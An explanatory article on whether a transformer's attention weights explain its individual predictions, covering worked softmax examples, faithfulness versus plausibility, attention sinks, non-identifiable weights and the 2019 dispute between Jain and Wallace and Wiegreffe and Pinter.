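# Explaining a transformer's individual predictions from its attention, without labelled test data

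## How a transformer makes one prediction, and what explaining it means

A transformer is a neural network that processes a text by repeatedly passing information between its words through a mechanism called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls it the standard architecture for building large language models. For each position in the text, the network computes a set of attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much information that position takes from each position it can draw on. Anyone who can run the model can also read these weights. Calvin University's course notebook *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* obtains them by switching on one option in the call that runs the model.

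An accurate record of a transformer's attention weights need not be an accurate account of why the model gave its output, and since 2019 researchers have disputed how much the two differ. The weights look like an explanation when most of the weight falls on one word just as the model produces another, and Vaswani and colleagues remarked that attention "could yield more interpretable models". Reading the weights this way also requires no list of correct answers, which nobody has for many uses of a language model. Following one prediction from start to finish helps show where the weights could differ from the reasons for the output.

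### Three tokens and one prediction

Given the text "Rome is in", a competent language model should continue with "Italy". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. We assume here that each word is one token. The model then looks up each token's embedding in a table. In the base model that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, an embedding is a vector of 512 numbers. They added a second vector to it that encodes the token's position, because attention by itself ignores word order.

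From here on, each of the three positions carries a running sum of vectors called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream equals the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which copy information from one position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately.

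The original 2017 transformer had one stack of layers to encode the source sentence and another, the decoder, to produce the translation. Most language models keep only the decoder and otherwise differ from the original in details. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) gives the equations of a present-day model, which uses a gated MLP and rescales the vectors before each part of a layer, rather than after it as the original did. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) sets aside the rescaling and the treatment of position, which reduces the update to addition: new stream = old stream + the heads' outputs + the MLP's output.

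Consider one head in the first layer, at the last position, "in", where the model must predict the next word. The head multiplies the vectors in the stream by three learned matrices. This yields a query for "in", which encodes what that position looks for, and a key and a value for each of the three positions. The key encodes what a position offers for matching, and the value is what the head copies from it. For all positions at once, the computation is

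Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values as rows, and dₖ is the number of entries in each key. The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by √dₖ gives the attention scores. The softmax function turns each row of scores into weights, and multiplying these weights by V gives a weighted sum of the values for each query.

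The attention heads in the 2017 transformer had keys of length 64, so √dₖ was 8. Suppose the query of "in" has dot products of 16, 8 and 0 with the keys of "Rome", "is" and "in". Dividing these by 8 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, which gives 7.389, 2.718 and 1, and divides each result by their sum, 11.107. The resulting weights are 0.665 for "Rome", 0.245 for "is" and 0.090 for "in". The head multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds the three together. It then multiplies the sum by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at "in".

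Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would have given the same weights as those in the example. A weight therefore shows how well a position matched relative to the others, not how good the match was in absolute terms. The weights in a row always add up to 1, so a head must distribute all its weight even when no position matches well. Each extra point of score multiplies a position's weight, relative to the others, by about 2.718. Without the division by 8, the dot products in the example would have put 0.9997 of the weight on "Rome". If the entries of queries and keys behave like independent random numbers with variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ, so longer keys produce more extreme scores. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the division because they suspected that such scores leave almost no gradient for training.

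A decoder also prevents each position from attending to later ones. Before the softmax, it sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. "Rome" can attend only to itself, "is" to two positions and "in" to all three, so each head has six weights that can differ from zero. A decoder with the 2017 model's six layers of eight heads would produce 288 such weights for these three words. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers.

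Elhage and colleagues observe that where a head copies from is separable from what it copies. Queries and keys determine the weights, while the value and output matrices determine what a given amount of weight does to the stream. A head with a weight of 0.665 on "Rome" may therefore have copied the city's identity, only the fact that the word is a name, or almost nothing. From the second layer on, the vector at "is" already includes whatever earlier heads copied there from "Rome", so a weight on that position is no longer a weight on the word "is" alone.

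The MLP follows the attention heads. In the 2017 design, it expands the vector at each position from 512 numbers to 2,048, replaces negative numbers with zero, and compresses the result back to 512. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation of the MLP as a memory, in which the first matrix detects patterns in the vector and the second adds something whenever a pattern is present. An MLP might well add a component that stands for Italy to the vector for "Rome", and no attention weight would show this. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their small models, partly because they had been much less successful at understanding them.

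After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "in" by an unembedding matrix to get one logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum, apart from the final rescaling. Ferrando and colleagues write each logit as one contribution from each head, one from each MLP, and one from the embedding of the last token. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) further divides the contribution of attention by input token.

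Elhage and colleagues point out that a model that only embeds and unembeds can predict the next token only from the current one, as "Obama" often follows "Barack". Adding MLPs would not change this, because each MLP takes input only from its own position. At "in", the model would have no information about "Rome", so any effect of "Rome" on the prediction "Italy" must pass through attention heads. This is the best reason to look at attention. But it doesn't mean the attention weights explain the prediction, because they leave out what the heads copied and what the MLPs did with it.

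### Three questions about one output

Suppose the model has produced "Italy". One can ask whether the output is correct, which parts of the input drove it, and by what steps the model produced it. Only the first question requires outside information, such as an atlas or a list of expected answers. The other two concern the run itself, and they remain open whether or not the output is correct. If the model had produced "France", its developers would want to know why more urgently. Even when the output is correct, the model might have produced it only because "Italy" often follows "is in" in its training text, with "Rome" playing no part.

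Researchers usually answer the question about inputs with a token attribution, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) defines as one importance score for each input token. These scores can come from attention weights, from gradients, which measure how sensitive a logit is to a small change in a token's embedding, or from simple substitute models that researchers fit to the model's behaviour around a single input.

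In leave-one-out, the simplest method, we remove a word, run the model again, and measure the change in the output. The example might look like this with invented logits.

| Input | Logit of "Italy" | Logit of "France" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome is in | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| is in (without "Rome") | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Rome in (without "is") | 5.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Rome is (without "in") | 2 | −2 | 4 |

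Removing "in" lowers the logit of "Italy" by 4 points, compared with 3 for "Rome" and half a point for "is". "In" matters most by this measure because it signals that a place name should follow. The order changes if the question is why the model preferred "Italy" to "France": removing "Rome" eliminates the whole difference, while removing "in" leaves it unchanged. Asking which inputs drove an output is therefore incomplete without specifying the alternative output. Ferrando and colleagues describe contrastive attributions, which build the alternative into the method because a plain attribution mixes grammatical fit with meaning.

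Leave-one-out also has weaknesses. It can produce ungrammatical inputs such as "Rome in", and Ferrando and colleagues warn that a model's behaviour on such inputs may be a poor guide to its behaviour on normal ones. They also state that a token has no influence if removing it changes nothing, but this rule can fail. In "Rome, the Eternal City, is in", either name for the city might be enough for the prediction, so removing one could have no effect even though the model used both. Sun gives a related case from fact-checking, where a claim and a piece of evidence both contain the name "Rodney". The match between the two occurrences supports the verdict, but a list with one number per token can't represent that match.

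Researchers use interventions to find out what steps led the model to an output. An intervention is a deliberate change to the input or to an internal component, made to see whether the output changes. Removing a component entirely is called an ablation. Leave-one-out is an intervention on the input. In an example of an internal intervention from Ferrando and colleagues, the output of one MLP during a run on one text replaces the same MLP's output during a run on another, and the prediction flips from "Italy" to "France". This kind of experiment shows that the component affects the output, which can't be shown by only observing the component. It requires two runs to compare, but no correct answer.

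### Faithful and plausible

Any of these methods can produce a wrong explanation, and people have judged explanations by two very different standards. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithful explanations, which accurately reflect the reasoning process that led to the model's output, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility does not depend on whether the model was correct, so a wrong output can come with a convincing but false explanation.

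Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful are dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. In their example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the highlights that look sensible, and their decisions improve. But the highlights are unfaithful by design, because the model didn't rely on those tokens in particular. Sun therefore treats utility, whether an explanation helps people reach their goals, as a third property to measure separately.

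Jacovi and Goldberg rule out two obvious ways to test whether an explanation is faithful. The first is to ask human judges, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". This is a little too strong, since Elhage and colleagues worked out what some heads do in models of one and two layers, and there an expert could check an explanation against the mechanism. Nobody can do that for a whole model of ordinary size. The second is to compare the explanation with a correct answer, rewarding it for pointing to the evidence a person would have used. This measures what the model should have done, so it will fail a faithful explanation of a mistake, which is often the explanation most worth having.

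What remains are indirect tests, and these rest on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg find three of them behind the literature, without endorsing them:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations that differ widely between two such inputs then count against the method.
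- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. Every heatmap, a picture that shades each word by its importance, presupposes this, and so do the tests that delete highlighted words to see whether the output changes.

None of the three assumptions is certain to hold. Two programs can sort every list correctly by different methods, so identical behaviour does not establish identical reasoning. In "Rome, the Eternal City", both names give the same clue, so their contributions to a prediction are not independent. A failed test may therefore be evidence against the assumption rather than the explanation, and the dispute about attention depended partly on which assumption each side had adopted.

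Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. They reason that every explanation simplifies and so will misdescribe the model on some inputs, which means a search for counterexamples will always succeed. Their standard seems right for attention too, although it is harder to apply because someone must decide how much faithfulness is enough.

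Jacovi and Goldberg argue that attention needs testing too, even though the weights are part of the computation. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim until someone has verified it, and attention is their example. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) defend another form of inherent interpretability in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They argue that explanations made after training have a structural weakness, because nothing in an ordinary model's training ties the explanation to the computation. Their remedy is to train a model whose predictions pass through concepts that people can read. An ordinary transformer has had no such training, and their criticism also applies to its attention weights, because the training objective was to predict the next token and did not include making the weights informative to a reader.

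### Inside or outside, with labels or without

A method may look inside the model or study only its inputs and outputs. Separately, it may or may not need labels, which are answers that someone has supplied in advance. Discussions of attention often treat these two distinctions as one when they contrast it with "black-box testing".

| | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks inside the model** | Attention analysis; interventions on internal components | Probes |
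| **Inputs and outputs only** | Leave-one-out | Labelled test |

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's internal vectors. Someone has to supply labels for that property, though not the correct answers for the model's own task. Madsen and colleagues note that a probe shows what information can be decoded from the vectors, not whether the model uses it. A labelled test scores the model's outputs on inputs with known correct answers, which measures how often the model is right on inputs of that kind.

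Attention analysis and labelled testing differ in both respects shown in the table, whether they need labels and whether they look inside the model, so comparing only those two cannot show which difference is responsible for a result. Leave-one-out helps to separate the differences because it needs no labels and works on a model whose users can see only its answers. It requires one extra run for each word and measures how the output changes. Since leave-one-out also does without correct answers, the case for reading attention has to rest on what the inside of the model adds.

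## Reading the attention weights directly

The simplest way to explain a prediction by attention is to name the tokens with the highest weights as the reason for it. If a head at the token "in" puts 0.665 of its weight on "Rome", on this view the model wrote "Italy" because of "Rome". Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, observe that early researchers rarely stated this assumption, though they treated pictures of attention as explanations.

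### From word alignments to heatmaps

The assumption made most sense in machine translation. Statistical translation systems of the early 1990s contained explicit alignments, which linked output words to source words. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes attention as the return of this idea in neural networks. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention in 2014 and called it an alignment model. When a translation system with attention produces the French word "chat", a high weight on "cat" in the source has an obvious meaning that any bilingual reader can check.

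*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reports that many researchers soon used attention weights to explain other networks too, mostly for individual decisions. A classifier's weights can't be checked the way a bilingual reader checks a translation model's, because a classifier gives one label for a whole text, such as "positive" for a film review, and that label isn't a translation of any particular word.

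Attention heatmaps of transformers spread with BERT, an encoder Google released in 2018, which others train further for tasks such as classification. Each position in BERT can attend to all others, including later ones. In 2019, Clark and colleagues found BERT heads that linked "baked" to its object "cake", or "her" to "lawyer". Kadem and Zheng think such clear patterns encouraged the belief that attention explains behaviour. But evidence of what a head tends to do across many sentences doesn't establish that it mattered for the label of any one sentence.

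A published "attention map" also may not show attention weights. In *Explaining Explanations*, Escouflaire, Bogaert and colleagues (2026) shaded the tokens of 1,000 French articles that a BERT-style model had classified as news or opinion. The maps highlighted reported speech in news, and evaluative adjectives and first-person pronouns in opinion. They scored the tokens with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the whole network, so the maps are not evidence about raw attention weights.

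### Choosing which weights to read

A head that processes n tokens produces an n × n table of weights. Row i contains the weights that position i assigns, and column j contains the weights that position j receives. To turn these tables into one heatmap, someone has to choose a row, layers and heads, then combine the results.

Which row to read depends on which position the model computes its output from. BERT-style classifiers put a special classification token at the start of the text and compute the label from that token's final vector, so Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, read its row in the last layer. A text generator computes the next token from the final vector at the last position, as Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, so the last row is the natural choice.

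A 200-token answer from a chat model has 200 such rows, and a heatmap for the whole answer has to merge them. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) averages each column instead, using the weights that a token receives from its own position and all later ones. This average measures how much attention the token receives in general, which can differ a lot from the weight it received for one prediction.

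The last layer's row also covers only the last transfer of information. By then, the vector at "in" already contains whatever earlier layers copied from "Rome", and the last row might show that information as weight from "in" to itself.

Each additional layer adds more heads to read. BERT base has 12 layers of 12 heads, so there are 144 rows for the same position. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has 16,128 heads in 126 layers. One can average the weights across heads or take the highest weight any head gives each token, and the two methods can disagree. Suppose three heads at "in" have the following weights.

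| | "Rome" | "is" | "in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Head 2 | 0.050 | 0.550 | 0.400 |
| Head 3 | 0.050 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| Average | 0.255 | 0.432 | 0.313 |
| Maximum | 0.665 | 0.550 | 0.450 |

Taking the maximum across the heads gives the highest score to "Rome", while taking the average gives it to "is". The average also counts every head equally, even if heads 2 and 3 add almost nothing to the residual stream.

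The choice of layer matters in real models too. Brunner and colleagues report that, in Clark and colleagues' measurements of BERT, the classification token attracted more attention on average in early layers, the separator token that marks the end of a passage in middle layers, and periods and commas in deep layers. Depending on the layer, a heatmap of the same text could highlight any of these, none of which relates to the text's subject. Someone who looks through 144 maps for a sensible one will probably find it, but will have chosen it because it looks plausible.

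### What a single weight establishes

A weight of 0.665 on "Rome" means that the head multiplied the value vector at "Rome" by 0.665 before adding it to its sum. We can establish this from a single run, without knowing the correct answer.

An attention weight scales a token's value vector, so the token's contribution to the head's output also depends on the length of that vector. Suppose "Rome" has a weight of 0.665 and a value vector of length 0.2, while "is" has a weight of 0.245 and a value vector of length 2. Their contributions have lengths of 0.133 and 0.49, so "is" contributes more despite its lower weight. For this reason, *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) measures the length of the weighted vector instead.

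### Attention sinks

Weight and contribution differ most at attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a sink as a token that collects a large share of attention but carries little information. In BERT-style models, the sinks are mainly the classification and separator tokens. In language models, the usual sink is the first token, often a start token that the software places before every text. Delimiters and words with little meaning can also become sinks.

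Barbero and colleagues measured sinks in three Llama 3.1 models on 170 prompts. They counted the heads whose weight on the start token, averaged over all rows, was at least 0.8. These made up 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. In the largest model, an average over all heads would therefore put more than 0.62 of the weight on a token that is the same in every prompt.

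Sinks arise partly because a head must place all its attention weight somewhere, even when no token has relevant information to copy. In that case, the head changes the residual stream least if the weight falls on a token with a short value vector. Barbero and colleagues give an example from the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B, where one head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token. In the text they examined, the start token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest. The head is almost inactive unless the previous token is an apostrophe, but a heatmap would show strong attention at every position.

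An experiment that Su and colleagues report supports this explanation. Researchers trained a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with an extra learned key and value in its attention layers. Spare attention weight could then go to the extra key, and the sinks on ordinary tokens disappeared.

Barbero and colleagues argue that inactive heads are useful because attention repeatedly averages vectors, which can make the vectors at different positions too similar to tell apart. Larger models and longer texts make this worse. To test the idea, they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The change spread much further when they removed the start token. They also trained small models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on very short texts and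 common in those trained on long ones, although the models predicted held-out text about equally well.

The first token is well placed to be a sink in a decoder because every later position can attend to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that attention never brings other tokens' information into the first position, because no tokens come before it. When Barbero and colleagues trained one of the same small models without a fixed start token, a sink formed on whatever token came first, which suggests that position matters more than the start token itself.

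When training had always included a start token in the first position, removing it from the input eliminated the attention sink but raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Leave-one-out and a raw heatmap would both rank this token as extremely important, and the model does depend on it. But because the token comes before every text, it can't explain why the model produced "Italy" for one text and "France" for another.

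Su and colleagues also describe how a token attracts so much weight. In early layers, MLPs write extremely large values into a few dimensions of its vector, which give its key a large dot product with most queries. The high weight then reflects a nearly fixed property of the token's vector and depends little on the attending position's query. In one model with thousands of small MLPs called experts, removing three of them made the sinks collapse and the model's output become repetitive.

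Deleting the sink from a heatmap and rescaling the remaining weights can make small weights look large. Suppose a head puts 0.95 of its weight on the start token, 0.04 on "Rome" and 0.01 on "is". After deletion and rescaling, "Rome" has a weight of 0.8, so the head appears to focus on "Rome" even though it copied only 4% of that token's value vector.

Some sinks also contribute a good deal. In the studies that Su and colleagues survey, what a head copies from its sinks is nearly the same at every position and in different texts, so it acts like a constant that the model adds each time. *BOS Summary* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, cites recent work arguing that the sink encodes global information that shapes the output. Binkowski and colleagues distinguish sinks with short value vectors from "computationally active" ones with long value vectors, which can dominate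 a head's output. They also found that the token with the highest column average was almost always in the prompt, whereas lower-ranked sinks were more often in the model's own answer. A high weight on a sink is therefore weak evidence about how much the sink contributes until someone checks its value vector.

### Attending to a position is not attending to its word

A heatmap shows each weight over a word, but in later layers the vector at that word's position already mixes information from several words. If an earlier head copied the city to the position of "is", and a later head at "in" retrieves it from there, the heatmap highlights "is" instead of the city, even though the weight is correct.

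Brunner and colleagues estimated how much of this mixing occurs in BERT. For each position and layer, they calculated how sensitive the vector was to small changes in each input token's embedding, and converted these sensitivities into shares that add up to 100%. The median share of the position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, another token had the largest share at 30% of positions.

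A vector can still identify its original word when most of its sensitivity is to other words. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map to reconstruct each token's input embedding from its last-layer vector, and the nearest match within the sentence was the right token 93% of the time. Labelling a column "Rome" is therefore a reasonable way to show which position the head copied from, but not which words the copied information came from.

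The problem is worse for heatmaps that add up a position's weights over several layers, because the same column stands for a different mixture in each layer. Brunner and colleagues criticise several earlier studies for this, and multi-layer methods are designed to track the mixtures instead. It is uncertain how far the percentages apply to current language models, because they come from a 12-layer encoder and the work on sinks suggests that large decoders restrict mixing by keeping many heads nearly inactive.

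### Different weights, same output

Even within a single head, different attention weights may produce the same output. Brunner and colleagues call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely, and they prove that the weights are not identifiable for long enough texts.

Suppose an attention head's value vectors have only one entry each, and three tokens have values of 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give an output of 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2. Weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 also give 2, and so do 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45. In a heatmap, the middle token would stand out with the second set of weights and look unimportant with the third. Since the rest of the model receives only the output, the prediction would be the same in all three cases.

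The same thing happens with 512 tokens, the longest text that BERT accepts, and value vectors of 64 entries:

1. One row has 512 weights, and the head's output at that position is a combination of value vectors with 64 independent directions at most.
2. Keeping the output fixed therefore imposes no more than 64 equations on the 512 weights. This leaves at least 512 − 64 = 448 independent directions in which the weights can change.
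3. The weights must still add up to 1, which is one more equation and leaves at least 447 directions.
4. No weight may be negative. Softmax weights are always greater than zero, so a small enough step in any of the 447 directions satisfies this condition too.

There are infinitely many alternative rows with the same output. With 64 tokens or fewer, there are normally none, because the equations determine the weights. Even when alternatives exist, they may all be close to the original. For example, if a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, the other weights are close to zero and can't fall much further.

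The weights the head used on this run still record what it copied, but the result casts doubt on the claim that the prediction depended on them. Naim and Asher (2024) argue in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* that a faithful explanation must support a statement of the form "had the weights been different, the prediction would have been different". That statement is false for any change to the weights that leaves the head's output the same. Other researchers have searched for adversarial weights that change the heatmap but not the prediction, with disputed results.

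In response to their proof, Brunner and colleagues proposed a corrected measure, effective attention. It subtracts the part of each row of weights that gives zero when multiplied by the value vectors. Sun and Marasović explain how to compute the resulting effective weights with a singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the directions that a matrix maps to zero.

In the three-token case, all three sets of weights have the same effective weights, about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43, which removes the ambiguity. But these numbers add up to 0.86, and in other cases some can be negative. They also don't show what the head copied. In the run with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the head took 80% of the second token's value, yet the third token has the highest effective weight. Effective attention is the set of numbers with the smallest sum of squares among all those that would give the same output.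 Sun and Marasović recommend it because it is the part of attention that contributes to the output, but this doesn't make it a more accurate record of what the head did in the run.

Effective attention changes the heatmaps. In Brunner and colleagues' averages for BERT, the peak on the separator token in the middle layers disappeared. Sun and Marasović compared raw and effective attention on five language tasks. The separator token lost its prominence in four, while the classification token kept its weight. They also used an image classifier to sort the maps by visual pattern. On a paraphrase recognition task, the share of maps with a vertical stripe, which appears when most positions attend to the same token, fell from 47% with raw attention to 17% with effective attention.

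This last result is puzzling because Brunner and colleagues report an average length of 58 tokens for a sample of the same paraphrase data, and the two measures should coincide for texts of up to 64 tokens. Sun and Marasović set a maximum length of 128 tokens. If they padded shorter texts to that length, the padding would have entered the calculation and could explain some of the change.

Naim and Asher propose a variant called efficient attention, in which each row still sums to 1. In the three-token case, it gives one third to each token for all three sets of weights. Efficient weights can be negative, although Naim and Asher claim to prove otherwise, so a row is not always a proper set of shares. With the same three values, original weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9 give efficient weights of about −0.09, 0.33 and 0.76.

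Another reply is that a head may be unable to produce the alternative weights. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that the proof ignores how a head computes its weights. Scores are dot products of queries and keys. With keys of 64 entries, the full table of scores has a rank of at most 64, meaning that all its rows are combinations of at most 64 of them. For each film review of 66 to 128 tokens, they constructed 1,000 alternative tables of weights that satisfied Brunner and colleagues' conditions. Every alternative required a table of scores with a rank above 64, so the head could not have produced it.

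This weakens the original argument but doesn't refute it. Bhardwaj and colleagues generated the alternatives at random, and a random table will almost always have too high a rank. They accept that other alternatives may meet the condition and that the weights may still not be unique.

A single row of attention weights is more tightly restricted if the keys are fixed and only the query can vary. The row then depends on the 64 numbers in the query, and keeping the output fixed imposes 64 equations, so in general the weights can't change gradually without changing the output. Whether a row of weights is ambiguous therefore depends on which parts of the computation we allow to vary.

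Bhardwaj and colleagues also changed the architecture to avoid the problem. They gave each head value vectors of 512 entries and added the heads' outputs. A one-layer classifier of this kind, with keys of 64 entries, labelled 87.7% of film reviews correctly, compared with 80.3% for the ordinary design. Its weights were unique for texts of up to about 380 tokens, although a unique weight can still fall on a sink.

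## The dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions

Attention weights explain a prediction only if the prediction depends on them, even when the weights are unique. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested for this dependence in trained models and concluded that ordinary attention weights do not provide meaningful explanations. A reply appeared the same year, and many papers followed. The early experiments mostly used recurrent networks, which transformers have since displaced, so their numerical results are now mainly of historical interest, but the arguments apply to any network with attention.

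### The case against attention weights

Jain and Wallace worked mainly with bidirectional LSTMs (BiLSTMs), which read a text word by word in both directions and produce a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight and adds up the weighted states, and a final layer turns the sum into a prediction. Each word has only one weight, so drawing a heatmap doesn't require choosing among rows, heads and layers.

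The tasks included classifying film reviews, news and hospital discharge summaries, answering questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The argument runs as follows:

- If attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should rank the words much as other measures of importance do.
- If they faithfully explain it, very different weights should lead to a different prediction.
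- In BiLSTMs, neither of these things happens consistently.
- Attention weights in BiLSTMs are therefore not faithful explanations.

To test the premise about rankings, Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0, and reversed ones −1. Where the two classes of a task gave different averages, the table shows both.

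| Task | BiLSTM weights and gradients | BiLSTM weights and leave-one-out | Averaging encoder's weights and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68 |

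A τ of 0.37 means the two rankings agree on the order of just over two thirds of the pairs, compared with half by chance. For 20 Newsgroups, the agreement is barely better than chance.

The averaging encoder in the last column is a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Its weights agree much better with the gradients, which suggests that the recurrent layers cause the disagreement. In a BiLSTM, the hidden state at "waste" can contain information from every other word in the review, and their hidden states can contain information from "waste".

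To illustrate this mixing with an invented example, suppose a classifier reads "what a waste" and its final layer would give the three hidden states scores of 0, 0 and −6, where negative scores indicate a negative review. With attention weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the weighted total is −4.8. Swapping the weights of "what" and "waste" raises the total to −0.6, and the probability that the review is positive rises from 0.01 to 0.35. If the recurrent layers have instead spread the information from "waste" across the text, the scores might be −4.9, −5 and −5.1. The original weights then give −5.07 and the swapped ones −4.93, so the probability stays at about 0.01. The prediction depends on the word "waste" in both cases, but after mixing it hardly depends on the weight at that word's position.

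Something like this may have happened in the paper's best-known example. A BiLSTM gave a hostile film review a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive, and its heatmap highlighted "waste". Jain and Wallace then constructed quite different attention weights that highlighted "was", and the score remained 0.01. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the output, and that highlighting either is therefore misleading.

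They tested the premise about alternative weights systematically. They shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output, which was 0.006 for the film review. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones while keeping the output almost the same (within 0.01 for classification). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that don't overlap. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to this maximum.

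The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the output a lot, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same output. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these summaries indicate diabetes almost by themselves. Attention weights therefore don't always fail as explanations, even in BiLSTMs, though they usually did in their experiments.

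### Weights as part of a trained model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding about rankings and called those experiments convincing. But they made two objections to the argument from alternative weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention weights depend on the rest of the model, because the attention layer computes them and is trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed that layer and chose new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them. An IMDB review has 179 tokens on average, so their search could adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single output number. Its success is unsurprising, for much the same reason that attention weights are not identifiable in long texts.

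This is a good objection to the adversarial search, and Jain and Wallace concede that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights. It is a weaker objection to changing weights at all, because testing whether the output depends on the weights requires changing them while holding something else fixed.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also reject the requirement that an explanation be unique. They write that attention offers "an explanation, not the explanation". If a text contains two clues and either would be enough for the prediction, naming only one is incomplete but not false. This argument seems right when a long search finds a single alternative set of attention weights. It doesn't help much with the shuffling results, because an output that barely changes under most of 100 random rearrangements of the weights hardly depends on where the weight falls.

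Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran their own tests on the classification tasks. In the simplest, they retrained the BiLSTM with uniform attention, which gives every word the same weight. They reported F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes. They concluded that the news datasets can't be used to settle the dispute, because changing the weights has little effect on a model that doesn't need attention. This excludes 20 Newsgroups, which had the lowest correlations in the table above. They kept IMDB, although its F1 fell by only about 0.02.

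They also trained new models to address their own objection. Each adversarial model used a single set of parameters for all texts and learned to reproduce the original model's outputs with different attention weights. The training loss was the difference between the two models' outputs minus a multiple of the difference between their attention weights, so a larger multiple favoured larger differences in attention.

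On IMDB, one such model had an average divergence of 0.405 from the original weights and an F1 of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original model. Another had a divergence of 0.691, almost the maximum, and still scored 0.888. On Diabetes, F1 held at 0.775 with a divergence of 0.409 but dropped to 0.690 at 0.646. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that the text-by-text search had greatly exaggerated how easily one can manipulate the weights. Their IMDB results nevertheless support Jain and Wallace more than the title of the reply suggests, since properly trained models gave nearly the same answers with almost entirely different weights.

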